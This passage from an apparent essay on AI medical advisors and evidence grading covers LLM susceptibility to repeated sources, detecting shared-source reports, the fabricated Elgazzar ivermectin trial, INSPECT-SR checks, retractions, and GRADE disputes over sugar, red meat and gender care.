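GPT-5.5 still credited the genuinely independent trial in every call, so the instruction had not simply made it reluctant to credit anything.

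A developer who uses grading as a defence cannot test an advisor by asking it questions about GRADE, because a model may answer correctly about a criterion and then ignore it in its recommendation. The instruction that helped GPT-5.5 stated both what to do and what should follow from it, unlike the expert-guided prompt in MedEvidence. But grouping reports by an identifier is much easier than judging whether missing data have biased a trial, so an equally clear instruction might not work for risk of bias.

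This grouping is mechanical enough that an ordinary program could do it before the model reads anything, which might also help models that don't follow the instruction. It would be especially useful in a system like META-RAG, whose heterogeneity filter could otherwise let four papers from one trial outweigh a single paper from another.

The evidence for all this is thin. The researchers selected the 14 families for their clear contrasts, and the repeated calls used identical inputs, so GPT-5.5's 15 errors in 15 calls on the first three families amount to three cases. They also rejected between 70 and 155 of the 550 outputs from each smaller model, mostly leaving whole sets of five calls without a result. They measured a label rather than advice. ARISE did corroborate the claim about erenumab, so a patient would have lost little from the error. The risk is greater when several papers report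 a single weak trial and nobody has run a second one.

### Which sources models prefer

Researchers usually have good reasons for publishing several papers on one trial, but on the web anyone can repeat a claim to make it look better supported. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how repetition competes with a source's credibility in *Whose Facts Win?* They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

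The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title made little difference. Since all the facts were invented, these preferences could only reflect the type of source.

Showing the same social media user's table twice and the government's table once reversed the models' preference for the government. All 13 models favoured the user's table, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, although the repetition added no new source. Two identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the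 number of people behind it.

An instruction to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. The researchers got better results by training Gemma-3-4B to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had answered it without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect by up to 79%, even for types of source not in the training data.

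Schuster and colleagues also found that when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. These models were all open-weight and had to answer without reasoning first, so stronger systems may behave differently.

### Paraphrases and distinct documents

A program can easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared paraphrases with distinct documents using GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents. On a sample of 200 questions, four models received growing numbers of documents that opposed their initial answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

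| Model | Changed its answer, distinct documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers overall than distinct documents did, but it took more of them to change an answer. In all four models, the answers that changed did so after an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents. With only one or two documents, distinct ones changed more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers. The test allowed up to ten documents, but the dataset averages fewer than five per side of a question, so distinct documents may sometimes have run out. This could explain part of the paraphrases' advantage.

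Repetition had less influence when the model started with one document on each side. In that case, distinct documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though not consistently the smaller models. An advisor therefore has good reason to search for opposing evidence even when its first results all agree.

Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer the most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents. This is still far too inaccurate for a developer to rely on the model to identify which documents swayed its answers.

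### Finding out which reports share a source

An advisor can discount repeated evidence only if it knows which reports share a source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether telling the model about a shared source is enough to make it do so. They used 80 false claims about invented people and presented each in a single news report, in three identical reports from different outlets, or in the same three reports with a note that all were reprints of one wire story.

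| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of false claims each model accepted. The note stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any, but it had no significant effect on the two smallest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have overreacted, because it had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, and three reprints are no weaker as evidence than one report.

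Removing the copies before the small models read the evidence helped them. In a test with real news articles that contained inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims without this filter. When it saw only one report from each detected group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by plain copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting. The filter also reduced the share of true claims phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points.

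Copies are hard to detect. A program that compared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checked whether a report contained new names, found most of the rewritten articles but only 17% of the reports that journalists had derived from a shared source. Such methods would probably also miss a later analysis of a clinical trial, which has new wording, new numbers and sometimes new authors.

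Bara proves that no method based only on the reports' content can always tell whether they come from the same study. Two independent studies may produce nearly identical reports, and one study may produce reports that look very different, so the same set of texts can justify different conclusions depending on where they came from. In an experiment with synthetic documents, a program that grouped reports by similarity responded strongly to changes in how the reports were written but hardly at all when the true number of sources quadrupled. When the reports were treated as independent, the share of uncertainty ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26% as the number of reports from one source rose from 1 to 32.

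Newer models can account for dependence between reports very well when they have the necessary information. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources, along with the reports' reliability and the exact degree of dependence between them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated almost exactly the right probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave too much weight to agreeing reports from the same source.

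An instruction to count only the first report from each source helped Haiku when the reports were highly dependent, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate unless the reports were complete duplicates. When reports shared a source label but had independent errors, the instruction raised the two models' average squared error by about 0.044, a third of the error that would remain even with a perfect calculation.

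An advisor that used only the first paper from each trial would lose information, such as results from longer follow-up. It would do better to keep all the papers, group them by registration number and state in the model's input which ones describe the same patients. Older trials often have no registration number. For those, the advisor would have to compare hospitals, dates and numbers of participants, as Cochrane reviewers do. It would also have to avoid claiming that one paper independently confirms another until it had checked that they report different trials.

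## Fabricated trials that passed quality appraisal

Grouping papers by trial helps an advisor only if the trial took place, and the standard appraisal tools are built on the assumption that it did. Assessors using RoB 2 take their answers from the investigators' report, so anyone who invents a trial can also invent good answers. The inventors of bixonimania put jokes in their papers to help readers see that the disease was fake. During the covid-19 pandemic, a report of a trial of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin contained no such deliberate clues, and it helped persuade experienced reviewers that the drug saved lives.

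### The Elgazzar preprint

By mid-November 2020, Elgazzar and five colleagues had posted a preprint on Research Square describing a randomised trial in Egypt with 600 participants. It reported far fewer deaths among covid-19 patients who took ivermectin. According to EBGH's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021), which quotes Nature, the preprint had more than 150,000 views and 30 citations before its withdrawal. The preprint also accounted for 15.5% of the effect in a meta-analysis in the American Journal of Therapeutics.

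That meta-analysis followed the usual rules. The reviewers searched for randomised trials, assessed each one with Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool and applied GRADE. Across fifteen trials with 2,438 patients, the relative risk of death with ivermectin was 0.38, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. In GRADE's standard wording, that rating means ivermectin likely reduces deaths.

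Andrew Hill, a well-respected HIV researcher, reached a similar result. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published Hill's meta-analysis, describes the episode in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). When Hill first presented the analysis, around the start of 2021, ivermectin seemed to cut deaths by 83%. Hill had contacted the investigators who ran the largest of the trials, and they repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. By the time Sax accepted the paper, additional studies had reduced the effect to 56%. Chemistry World's *Ivermectin debacle exposes flaws in meta-analysis methodology* reports that the drug's supporters widely cited that figure.

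### What the data file contained

Elgazzar and colleagues had offered their data "on reasonable request" and given a link to a password-protected file. Jack Lawrence, a medical student, paid for an account with the file-sharing service and guessed the password, which was 1234. Lawrence then asked Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in numbers, to look at the spreadsheet. In Brown's *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (2021), the list of faults is long:

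- In the control group for mild and moderate disease, 19 patients were near-copies of other patients, often with one initial changed. In the control group for severe disease, about 60 rows repeated the records of about 32 patients, including the misspelling "coguh".
- One patient left hospital on 31 June. Another 120 had entered the trial before the day on which it supposedly began.
- Of the 600 ages, 410 were even numbers. Of 400 values for ferritin, a blood protein, only 3 ended in the digit 3, when chance would give about 40.
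- Among patients with mild or moderate disease, 25 of those on ivermectin had lost their sense of taste, compared with none of the controls.

The death counts did not match either. MalaysiaNow (2021) quotes Lawrence as saying that the preprint reported four deaths among the 100 controls with mild or moderate disease, while the file contained none. For patients with severe disease who received ivermectin, the preprint reported two deaths and the file contained four. Elgazzar did not reply to questions from Lawrence and the Guardian. Brown concluded that the file did not faithfully represent the trial's results and that somebody had probably manipulated it extensively by hand. Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, eight days after Hill's meta-analysis appeared.

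Nobody could have found the copied patients by reading the preprint, but it did contain some warning signs. The investigators had registered the trial only after posting their first results, and they had plagiarised some of the text. One row of numbers was also close to impossible. For any set of values,

(standard deviation)² ≤ (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum)

In the preprint, hospital stays in the severe control group ranged from 9 to 25 days, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 8. The formula gives a maximum standard deviation of √(7 × 9) = 7.9. The reported 8 is just possible because of rounding, but only if most patients stayed close to 9 days or close to 25. A short program could have run this check on the day the preprint appeared.

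### The estimate without the suspect trials

One trial supplied only 15.5% of the effect, so the rest came from other trials. Lawrence, Brown and others also questioned a trial from Iran, published in the Asian Pacific Journal of Tropical Medicine, because its groups differed at baseline in ways that randomisation should have prevented. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) quotes a notice on a meta-analysis that had included the Iranian trial. According to the notice, excluding the suspicious data "appears to raise questions" about whether ivermectin reduces deaths, and the investigation was inconclusive.

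Hill offered to retract the original paper and published a new analysis in early 2022. When Hill's team left out the fraudulent and potentially flawed trials, the effect on survival shrank so much that Sax calls it "meaningless". A later meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, also found no significant effect on deaths.

| Meta-analysis | Relative risk of death | 95% confidence interval |
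|---|---|---|
| Hill, first presentation | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| American Journal of Therapeutics, 2021 | 0.38 | 0.19 to 0.73 |
| Hill, as published in July 2021 | 0.44 | |
| Later meta-analysis, hospital patients | 0.94 | 0.74 to 1.20 |
| Later meta-analysis, outpatients | 0.88 | 0.55 to 1.42 |

The last two rows also include large trials that had not finished in 2021, so the change did not come only from removing bad trials.

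GRADE did better in another review, which was submitted to the journal Diagnostics in August 2021 with the Elgazzar trial still included, a month after the trial's withdrawal. Cruciani explains in *Correction* that the reviewers had not known about the withdrawal, but had already rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low because most of the included studies had a risk of bias. An advisor that relied on this rating would have been suitably cautious about ivermectin, but only because of faults in the other trials. If those trials had been sound, the reviewers would have had no reason under GRADE's rules to mark down a fabricated trial that was well described.

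### False data with and without patient records

Lawrence, Brown and three colleagues argued in Nature Medicine in 2021 that meta-analyses based on summary data alone are "inherently unreliable". As a remedy, they proposed that reviewers inspect individual patient data, meaning the spreadsheet with a row for every participant.

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) provides the best evidence for this. Carlisle, an editor of the journal, checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. "False data" included duplicated figures, copied blocks of cells, impossible values and incorrect calculations. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if false data made it fatally flawed.

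| | Trials | False data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 44% | 26% |
| Without | 373 | 2% | 1% |

The two rows are not a fair comparison, because at first Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal requested them routinely from the seven countries that submitted the most trials. Carlisle's figures imply that 59 of the 137 spreadsheets received after that, or 43%, contained false data. Across all submissions, the share of trials with detected false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% afterwards. False data is unlikely to have become seven times as common so suddenly, so most of the rise probably comes from better detection. However, the judgements were one person's opinion, and Carlisle knew which country each trial came from.

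An AI advisor can usually read the paper but not the spreadsheet, as in the second row. Even Carlisle's statistical test for suspicious baseline tables gave unremarkable results for 84% of the trials with false data. After one journal rejected these trials, about a third of them still appeared in print.

Requests for data will not solve the problem alone. Carlisle missed copied sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that a medical student had made up the numbers. The data from many older trials no longer exist, and privacy rules limit what investigators can share. The Elgazzar preprint shows that a promise to share data means little by itself.

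### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

The largest study of what happens after such trials enter the literature is *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (VITALITY), in which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled the results of at least one, then repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

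| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance gained or lost | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About four in five meta-analyses kept their direction and significance after the retracted trials were removed. The results of small meta-analyses changed more often, and in 5% of the affected meta-analyses every trial had been retracted. One review compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials included, nausea was 36% more common on droperidol. Journals later retracted 16 of the trials, and the remaining three gave a relative risk of 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.33.

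Xu and colleagues also found 157 guideline documents that drew on the 68 most seriously distorted reviews. The recommendations in these documents were not necessarily wrong. One guideline on nausea, for example, cited the droperidol review but did not use that comparison. The researchers counted trials retracted for any reason, and 29% of these had no recorded problem with their data.

Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after a journal had already retracted one of their trials, even though retractions should be easy to check. The median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the trials took more than seven years to be retracted. A language model trained in that interval can learn the result but not the retraction, so it may repeat the result when it answers from memory. Later training may include the retraction notice, but it will also include the texts that repeat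 the original finding.

Searching the web does not reliably help either. On 10 August 2021, the page for Hill's first meta-analysis still had no link to the journal's expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021). Brown had also posted copies of the withdrawn Elgazzar preprint so that researchers could still examine it. An advisor that found one would see a randomised trial with no warning attached.

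An advisor therefore needs to look up each trial in a database of retractions when it answers. For a systematic review, it should look up the included trials too. Most of the reviews that Xu and colleagues found had never been corrected, so checking only the review's own status would miss the retracted trials.

### When a trial report costs little to invent

Unlike these cases, most papers in the surge that Spick and colleagues measured analyse real, openly available datasets. They can still mislead, the GRADE Working Group explains, because researchers who test many predictors against many outcomes will find some associations by chance, and these papers often present them without correcting for the number of tests. The titles have also become formulaic. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025.

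GRADE initially rates evidence from observational studies as low certainty. This offers some protection against fabricated observational studies, but it also gives forgers a reason to invent randomised trials instead.

The odds argument shows how much easy forgery weakens a trial report as evidence. The earlier illustration gave a positive, unbiased trial a likelihood ratio of 16, assuming the trial had been run. Suppose instead that 8% of trial reports are fabricated, the overall share Carlisle classed as zombies, and that every fabricated trial is positive. A positive report then has a probability of 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.816 if the treatment works and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.126 if it does not. The ratio falls to 6.5, and a claim that starts at 10% rises to 42% instead of 64%. If 26% of reports are fabricated, the ratio is 2.9 and the claim rises to 24%. At 60%, the ratio is about 1.5,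 the same as for the eloquent case report.

A grader that gives credit for the words "randomised" and "double-blind" will also give it to fabricated trials that use them. META-RAG and the MedEvidence prompt both reward study design in this way, which is reasonable as long as most reports are honest. To keep such rules useful, an advisor has to check details that a forger cannot fake just by writing a better report, such as the date a public registry received the trial's plan.

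### INSPECT-SR

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 21 questions for judging whether a randomised trial is trustworthy. When the developers applied an earlier list of checks to trials in 50 Cochrane reviews, they found no relationship between a trial's trustworthiness and its risk-of-bias or GRADE ratings. The meta-analyses in that test included at most five trials each, but the result suggests that the usual appraisal does not detect untrustworthy trials.

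The developers started with 76 possible checks. They surveyed experts in two rounds, with 134 completing the second, and kept the checks that at least 80% rated as useful. Online meetings then reduced the remaining 29 to 21.

| Domain | Number of checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | Retractions, expressions of concern, notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Ethical approval, late or missing registration, implausible recruitment |
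| Text and figures | 2 | Duplicated text or tables, manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Impossible averages, incorrect statistics, implausible baseline data or effects |

Reviewers judge each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall judgement should normally be at least as severe as the judgement for the worst domain. A retraction is usually enough for serious concerns, but no fixed number of problems requires that judgement. Reviewers should exclude trials with serious concerns before assessing risk of bias, and should run the analysis with and without trials that raise some concerns.

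Forty people tested a draft of the tool, taking a median of 45 minutes per trial. Thirty-seven thought their judgements were reasonable, and 28 said they would use the tool again. This shows that reviewers find it workable, but no one has measured how many fake trials it catches. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against measuring its accuracy by comparing its results with retractions, because journals leave many untrustworthy trials unretracted. That objection is fair, but a test that mixed deliberately fabricated trials with trustworthy ones would avoid the problem.

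The Elgazzar preprint would have failed several checks before anyone opened the spreadsheet. The trial was registered late, some of the preprint's text was copied from other sources, and the completion date was 30 October 2020 in the registry but 15 September in the preprint. Each of these checks is on the list for every trial, so finding the faults would not have depended on already knowing where to look.

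### Checks that an AI advisor could run

Wilkinson and colleagues expect AI tools to help with the assessment, and a research project is already testing language models on it. Some of the 21 checks suit a program better than a person.

Checking for retractions and other notices requires only a database lookup with the paper's identifier and the investigators' names. A program should run this lookup instead of having the model answer from memory.

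**Registration** is nearly as simple to check. A program should fetch the registry entry, because the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested failed to retrieve trial protocols. The program can then compare the registration date with the start of recruitment, and a model can compare the planned outcomes with the reported ones. Of the retracted trials in VITALITY, 81% were unregistered. Many genuine older trials are also unregistered, so a missing registration is a warning sign but doesn't prove fabrication.

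**Impossible numbers** can be detected with arithmetic. If 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. A program can also recalculate p-values. In one zombie trial that Carlisle detected without a spreadsheet, 21 of 23 p-values were incorrect. Another trial reported 32 counts of patients, all even. If the counts were independent, the odds against that would be about four billion to one.

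Other checks are harder to automate. An assessor has to know something about a hospital to judge whether it could have recruited 600 patients in three months. Detecting image manipulation requires specialised software. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend asking investigators to resolve uncertainties, but an advisor cannot do this while a user waits, and doing it gave Hill false reassurance.

Arithmetic checks mainly catch careless forgers. Whoever filled in the Elgazzar spreadsheet copied rows and typed dates by hand. A forger with a language model could write a program that simulates 600 different patients, with realistic ages and evenly spread final digits, and calculates every statistic correctly. Even checking individual patient data might not expose such a trial. Wilkinson and colleagues think their tool will detect and deter many more fakes than it helps to create, but they acknowledge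 that nobody yet knows how well forgers could get around it. The forger would still have to register the trial months before publishing it, and reviewers could contact the named hospital.

An advisor also has to be careful about how it reports a failed INSPECT-SR check, because honest mistakes can produce the same contradictions as fraud. Accusing a named researcher because of an incorrect p-value could do serious harm. The advisor can instead state what it found, such as a registration date later than the first results, and give its answer with and without the trial. In early 2021, an advisor that did this for ivermectin would have had to tell users that the apparent benefit depended partly on a trial with unexplained contradictions.

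## Disputes over what a low grade permits: sugar, red meat and gender care

Evidence grading can make a sound claim look weak. GRADE assessors rate the evidence for most dietary advice and much of medicine as low or very low certainty. Anyone who dislikes a piece of advice can therefore pay for a careful review, get an accurate low rating and present it as a refutation. An AI advisor that simply discounted weak evidence would be easy to exploit this way.

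### Sugar limits and an industry-funded review

*The Scientific Basis of Guideline Recommendations on Sugar Intake*, a review by Erickson, Sadeghirad and colleagues, appeared in the Annals of Internal Medicine in December 2016. The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which gets money from food manufacturers such as Coca-Cola, Hershey's and Kraft, paid for it. The review assessed whether nine sugar guidelines, including those of the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture, deserved trust, not whether sugar is harmful. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the reviewers used two standard tools, AGREE II for the guidelines and GRADE for the evidence. The guidelines scored poorly for rigour, applicability and editorial independence, and the evidence behind their recommendations was of low to very low quality.

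The guideline panels also disagreed with one another. Bederka reports that seven of their recommendations gave no number and the other five set limits ranging from 5% to 25% of daily calories. On a 2,000-calorie diet, that is 25 to 125 grams of sugar a day. The panels considered different harms, including tooth decay, weight gain and sugar displacing more nutritious food. Erickson and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be "no reliable evidence" linking any of these limits strongly to health, and that the guidelines did not meet the criteria for trustworthy recommendations.

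Critics accused the food industry of manufacturing doubt. EpiMonitor's *Latest Review on Sugar Intake Comes Under Fire* quotes Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University, who said the paper came "right out of the tobacco industry's playbook". Barry Popkin of the University of North Carolina complained that the reviewers had ignored hundreds of randomised trials showing harm from excess sugar. The journal printed the review alongside a hostile editorial, whose co-author Dean Schillinger argued that nearly all the evidence shows sugar causing obesity and type 2 diabetes. Mars also denounced the paper, although it is a confectionery company with ties to ILSI.

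The reviewers first stated that they had designed and run the study independently of ILSI, then corrected this after the Associated Press found that ILSI had given input on the proposal. One reviewer also sat on the scientific advisory board of the sugar company Tate & Lyle, according to *Industry-funded study says advice to eat less sugar is based on bad science*, a post on Nestle's blog, Food Politics.

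Bradley Johnston, one of the lead researchers, replied that nobody should use the review to justify eating more sugar. KQED reports that he objected to panels "making strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence", which GRADE discourages. In the paper, the researchers acknowledged the financial conflict of interest and told readers to consider the results carefully. Some journalists who had joined the criticism later changed their minds, and in The Counter's *Why everyone (including us) was wrong about the sugar guidelines controversy* they urged readers to check a study before getting outraged about it.

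Much of the dispute arose because people were addressing two different questions, whether the evidence supported particular sugar limits and whether people should eat less sugar. Erickson and colleagues rated the evidence that panels had used to support the limits, and a person can doubt that 10% is the right limit without thinking sugar is harmless. But their rating was no reason to drop the advice. Nestle asked whether dietary guidelines were supposed to tell people to eat more sugar instead. The evidence on long-term harm will stay imperfect because nobody can feed large groups controlled amounts of sugar for decades, and eating less has little downside for most people. A panel that followed GRADE strictly could have kept the advice and labelled it weak. US officials have since made the advice stricter. The newest national guidelines state that no amount of added sugar belongs in a healthy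 diet and that children should avoid it entirely through age 10, according to the Global Food Institute's *The new sugar guidelines are ambitious, but policy is key to making them work*.

A sponsor can benefit from a review without biasing it. ILSI could expect almost any dietary guideline to get a low rating, so it only needed someone to grade the advice on sugar. An advisor searching in early 2017 would have found a systematic review in a leading journal, a type of source that most grading schemes rank near the top. To avoid being steered by the choice of question, the advisor would also have to grade the claim that people can safely exceed the sugar limits. That claim is based on much the same studies and would score no better.

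### Red meat and the starting level of cohort studies

Johnston also led the next disputed project, a set of guidelines from a consortium called NutriRECS. *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019) suggested that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. The recommendations, one for each kind of meat, were both weak and based on low-certainty evidence. The panel had four systematic reviews of the health effects and a fifth of how people weigh their health against eating meat. *New guidelines challenge current red meat recommendations* (Potts) reports that both votes were 11 to 3. The three dissenters wanted a weak recommendation to eat less.

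Most research on meat and disease comes from cohort studies, in which investigators record what people eat and follow them for years. GRADE initially rates this evidence as low certainty because of confounding, since people who eat a lot of meat may also smoke more or exercise less. NutriRECS had already committed to using GRADE in its protocol, *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*.

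The size of an effect can raise a cohort result to moderate certainty only if the exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and single foods rarely have effects that large. Suppose a food raises the lifetime risk of some disease from 50 in 1,000 to 60. The relative risk is 1.2, far too small to raise the rating, yet it means 10,000 extra cases in every million people who eat the food. A dose-response gradient could still raise the rating, but the coffee studies had a gradient too. Without a trial lasting decades, the evidence for a real harm of this size might never be rated above low.

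Nutrition epidemiologists therefore objected to using GRADE. In *Experts Recommend Dietary Guidelines Exclude Red and Processed Meat* (2020), the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine (PCRM), which campaigns for plant-based diets, describes a paper by Harvard researchers who reassessed the evidence with criteria they considered more appropriate for diet. They found that red and processed meat were closely associated with diabetes and higher mortality. The best reason for a different scale is that GRADE rates nearly every finding about diet as low, so it cannot separate good nutritional research from bad. But observational studies are still subject to confounding even when trials are hard to run, which is the best reason for keeping GRADE. An advisor could address both points by reporting the low grade along with how large and consistent the cohort studies are and how well they adjust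 for confounding.

The recommendation also depended on values. The panel judged that, for most people, a possibly lower risk of cancer, heart disease and diabetes would not justify giving up food they enjoy and changing how they cook. It did not consider environmental impact or animal welfare. Someone who cares about either, or who would give up bacon for a small chance of avoiding cancer, could accept all the panel's ratings of the evidence and still decide to eat less meat.

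A few days after publication, the New York Times reported that Johnston had not listed the ILSI money for the sugar review on the disclosure form for the meat guidelines. Johnston answered that the form covered the previous three years and that the money had arrived earlier. The journal later corrected *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* to add a different grant, from Texas A&M's agricultural research agency. The panel had set strict limits on its members' conflicts of interest. Old funding does not change the design of a cohort study, but it gives readers a reason to look closely at the panel's judgements about values, which they cannot check against a study.

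### "Uncertain" and "shown not to work"

In the livestock trade press, Fortozo (2019) summarised the meat guidelines as suggesting that red and processed meat does not harm health (*Guide*, Western Livestock Journal). The guideline panel had said that eating less of this meat might lower the risk of serious disease, but that it was not sure.

Two examples in GRADE's handbook show the difference. In a single trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease, four of five patients on probiotics went into remission, as did five of the six other patients. The relative risk was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.69, so probiotics might almost halve the chance of remission or raise it by more than half. In seven trials of treatments for narrowed neck arteries, 16 of 1,482 patients died after angioplasty and 19 of 1,465 died after surgery. The death rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with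 a confidence interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 1.0 in the other. If patients care only about differences larger than one point, these trials show that the two procedures are about equally safe.

Only the artery trials justify telling a patient that the choice hardly affects survival, though a careless summary would report "no significant difference" for both.

Very weak evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the probability of a claim. A well-run negative trial, with the ratio of 0.20/0.95 used earlier, would lower that probability from 50% to 17%. An advisor that treats a low grade as evidence against a claim makes a similar reduction without having such a trial. The models in MedEvidence often made a related mistake, confusing "uncertain" with "no difference".

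### Gender care and the McMaster reviews

This confusion matters a great deal in the dispute over treating gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel because their gender identity does not match their sex. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada, including Guyatt, reviewed studies of puberty blockers (drugs that pause puberty), hormones and mastectomies in people under 26. According to gidmk's *A Fight Over Evidence-Based Medicine And Gender Affirming Care*, they found some evidence that blockers and hormones improve mental health, but its quality was so low that the benefit remains highly uncertain. Many of the studies had no control group.

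A team at the University of York had reached almost the same result for the Cass review in Britain. This agreement supports the low rating, but it adds no evidence about whether the treatments work, because the two teams read nearly the same studies.

The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM) paid for the McMaster reviews. It thinks young people should get these treatments only in carefully controlled research. In August 2025, Guyatt and colleagues issued a statement about how others were using the reviews. They called it "unconscionable" to forbid clinicians to provide gender-affirming care, and "profoundly misguided" to treat care as bad because its evidence is of low certainty. In their view, low certainty makes the patient's own values more important, since clinicians have no clear answer to offer.

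Both the funding and the statement drew criticism. Guyatt told Mother Jones that SEGM had "behaved very badly" by obscuring its position. SEGM disputed this and said it had demanded corrections to the statement. City Journal reports that SEGM was open with McMaster throughout. *Open Letter to McMaster University*, which Hughes wrote for the campaign group Genspect, says that Guyatt later admitted he had not read the statement carefully and disowned its phrase "medically necessary". Guyatt's position is more cautious than the statement's. According to The Advocate, he wants doctors to provide the care with caution and sees some appeal in restricting treatments such as hormones to research.

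The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) favoured restriction. An executive order called "Protecting Children From Chemical and Surgical Mutilation" had given the department 90 days to publish a review of the evidence (Dawson, 2025, *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Report on Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*). By then 27 states already had laws banning young people's access to gender care. The department released *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (HHS, 2025) in May and a final version, with peer reviews and replies, in November. In a later declaration, HHS cited the report and stated that current evidence "does not support a favorable risk/benefit profile" for the treatments in minors. The report's supplement (HHS, 2025) lists a methodologist with a doctorate from McMaster, so training in the same methods did not produce the same policy.

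A serious argument for restricting gender care can be made without treating low-certainty evidence as proof that the care fails. justdad7180, in *More on the McMaster Mess*, argues that doctors may refuse a treatment when its benefit is uncertain and its risks are better established. Jacques Robert, an emeritus professor of medicine in Bordeaux, writes in a comment on gidmk's post that hormone treatment can last a lifetime, that adolescents are still finding out who they are, and that "first, do no harm" doesn't depend on evidence grading. Robert also denies that reviewers can dictate what other doctors conclude from their work, even when that work is sound.

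GRADE's handbook has provisions that fit this argument. It allows a strong recommendation against a treatment when the harm is well established and the benefit is not. It also allows panels to recommend a treatment only within research when the evidence is too thin to support a decision, further research has large potential to reduce the uncertainty, and that research is worth its cost.

Opponents of bans reply that refusing treatment is also a choice that needs evidence. gidmk knows of no studies on whether therapy, the main alternative, benefits young people with gender dysphoria, so a ban would replace a poorly supported option with one that has even less support. Other medicine relies on similar evidence. In a 2023 review of Ireland's national guidelines, about half of the recommendations were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. A ban also goes further than any GRADE recommendation.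 According to the GRADE handbook, clinicians, insurers and courts "should never view recommendations as dictates", because even a strong one will be wrong for some patients.

Both sides can accept the low rating for benefit. They disagree about how serious and how certain the harms are, how young people fare without treatment, and whether an adolescent can make such a decision. Researchers could study the first two questions, and assessors could grade the evidence for each outcome. The third is partly ethical and legal, so grading the evidence cannot settle it. An advisor helping a worried parent should therefore say how certain the evidence is for each option, including therapy and waiting, and should not claim that the evidence by itself requires either the treatment or a ban.

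### McBride's letter on thalidomide

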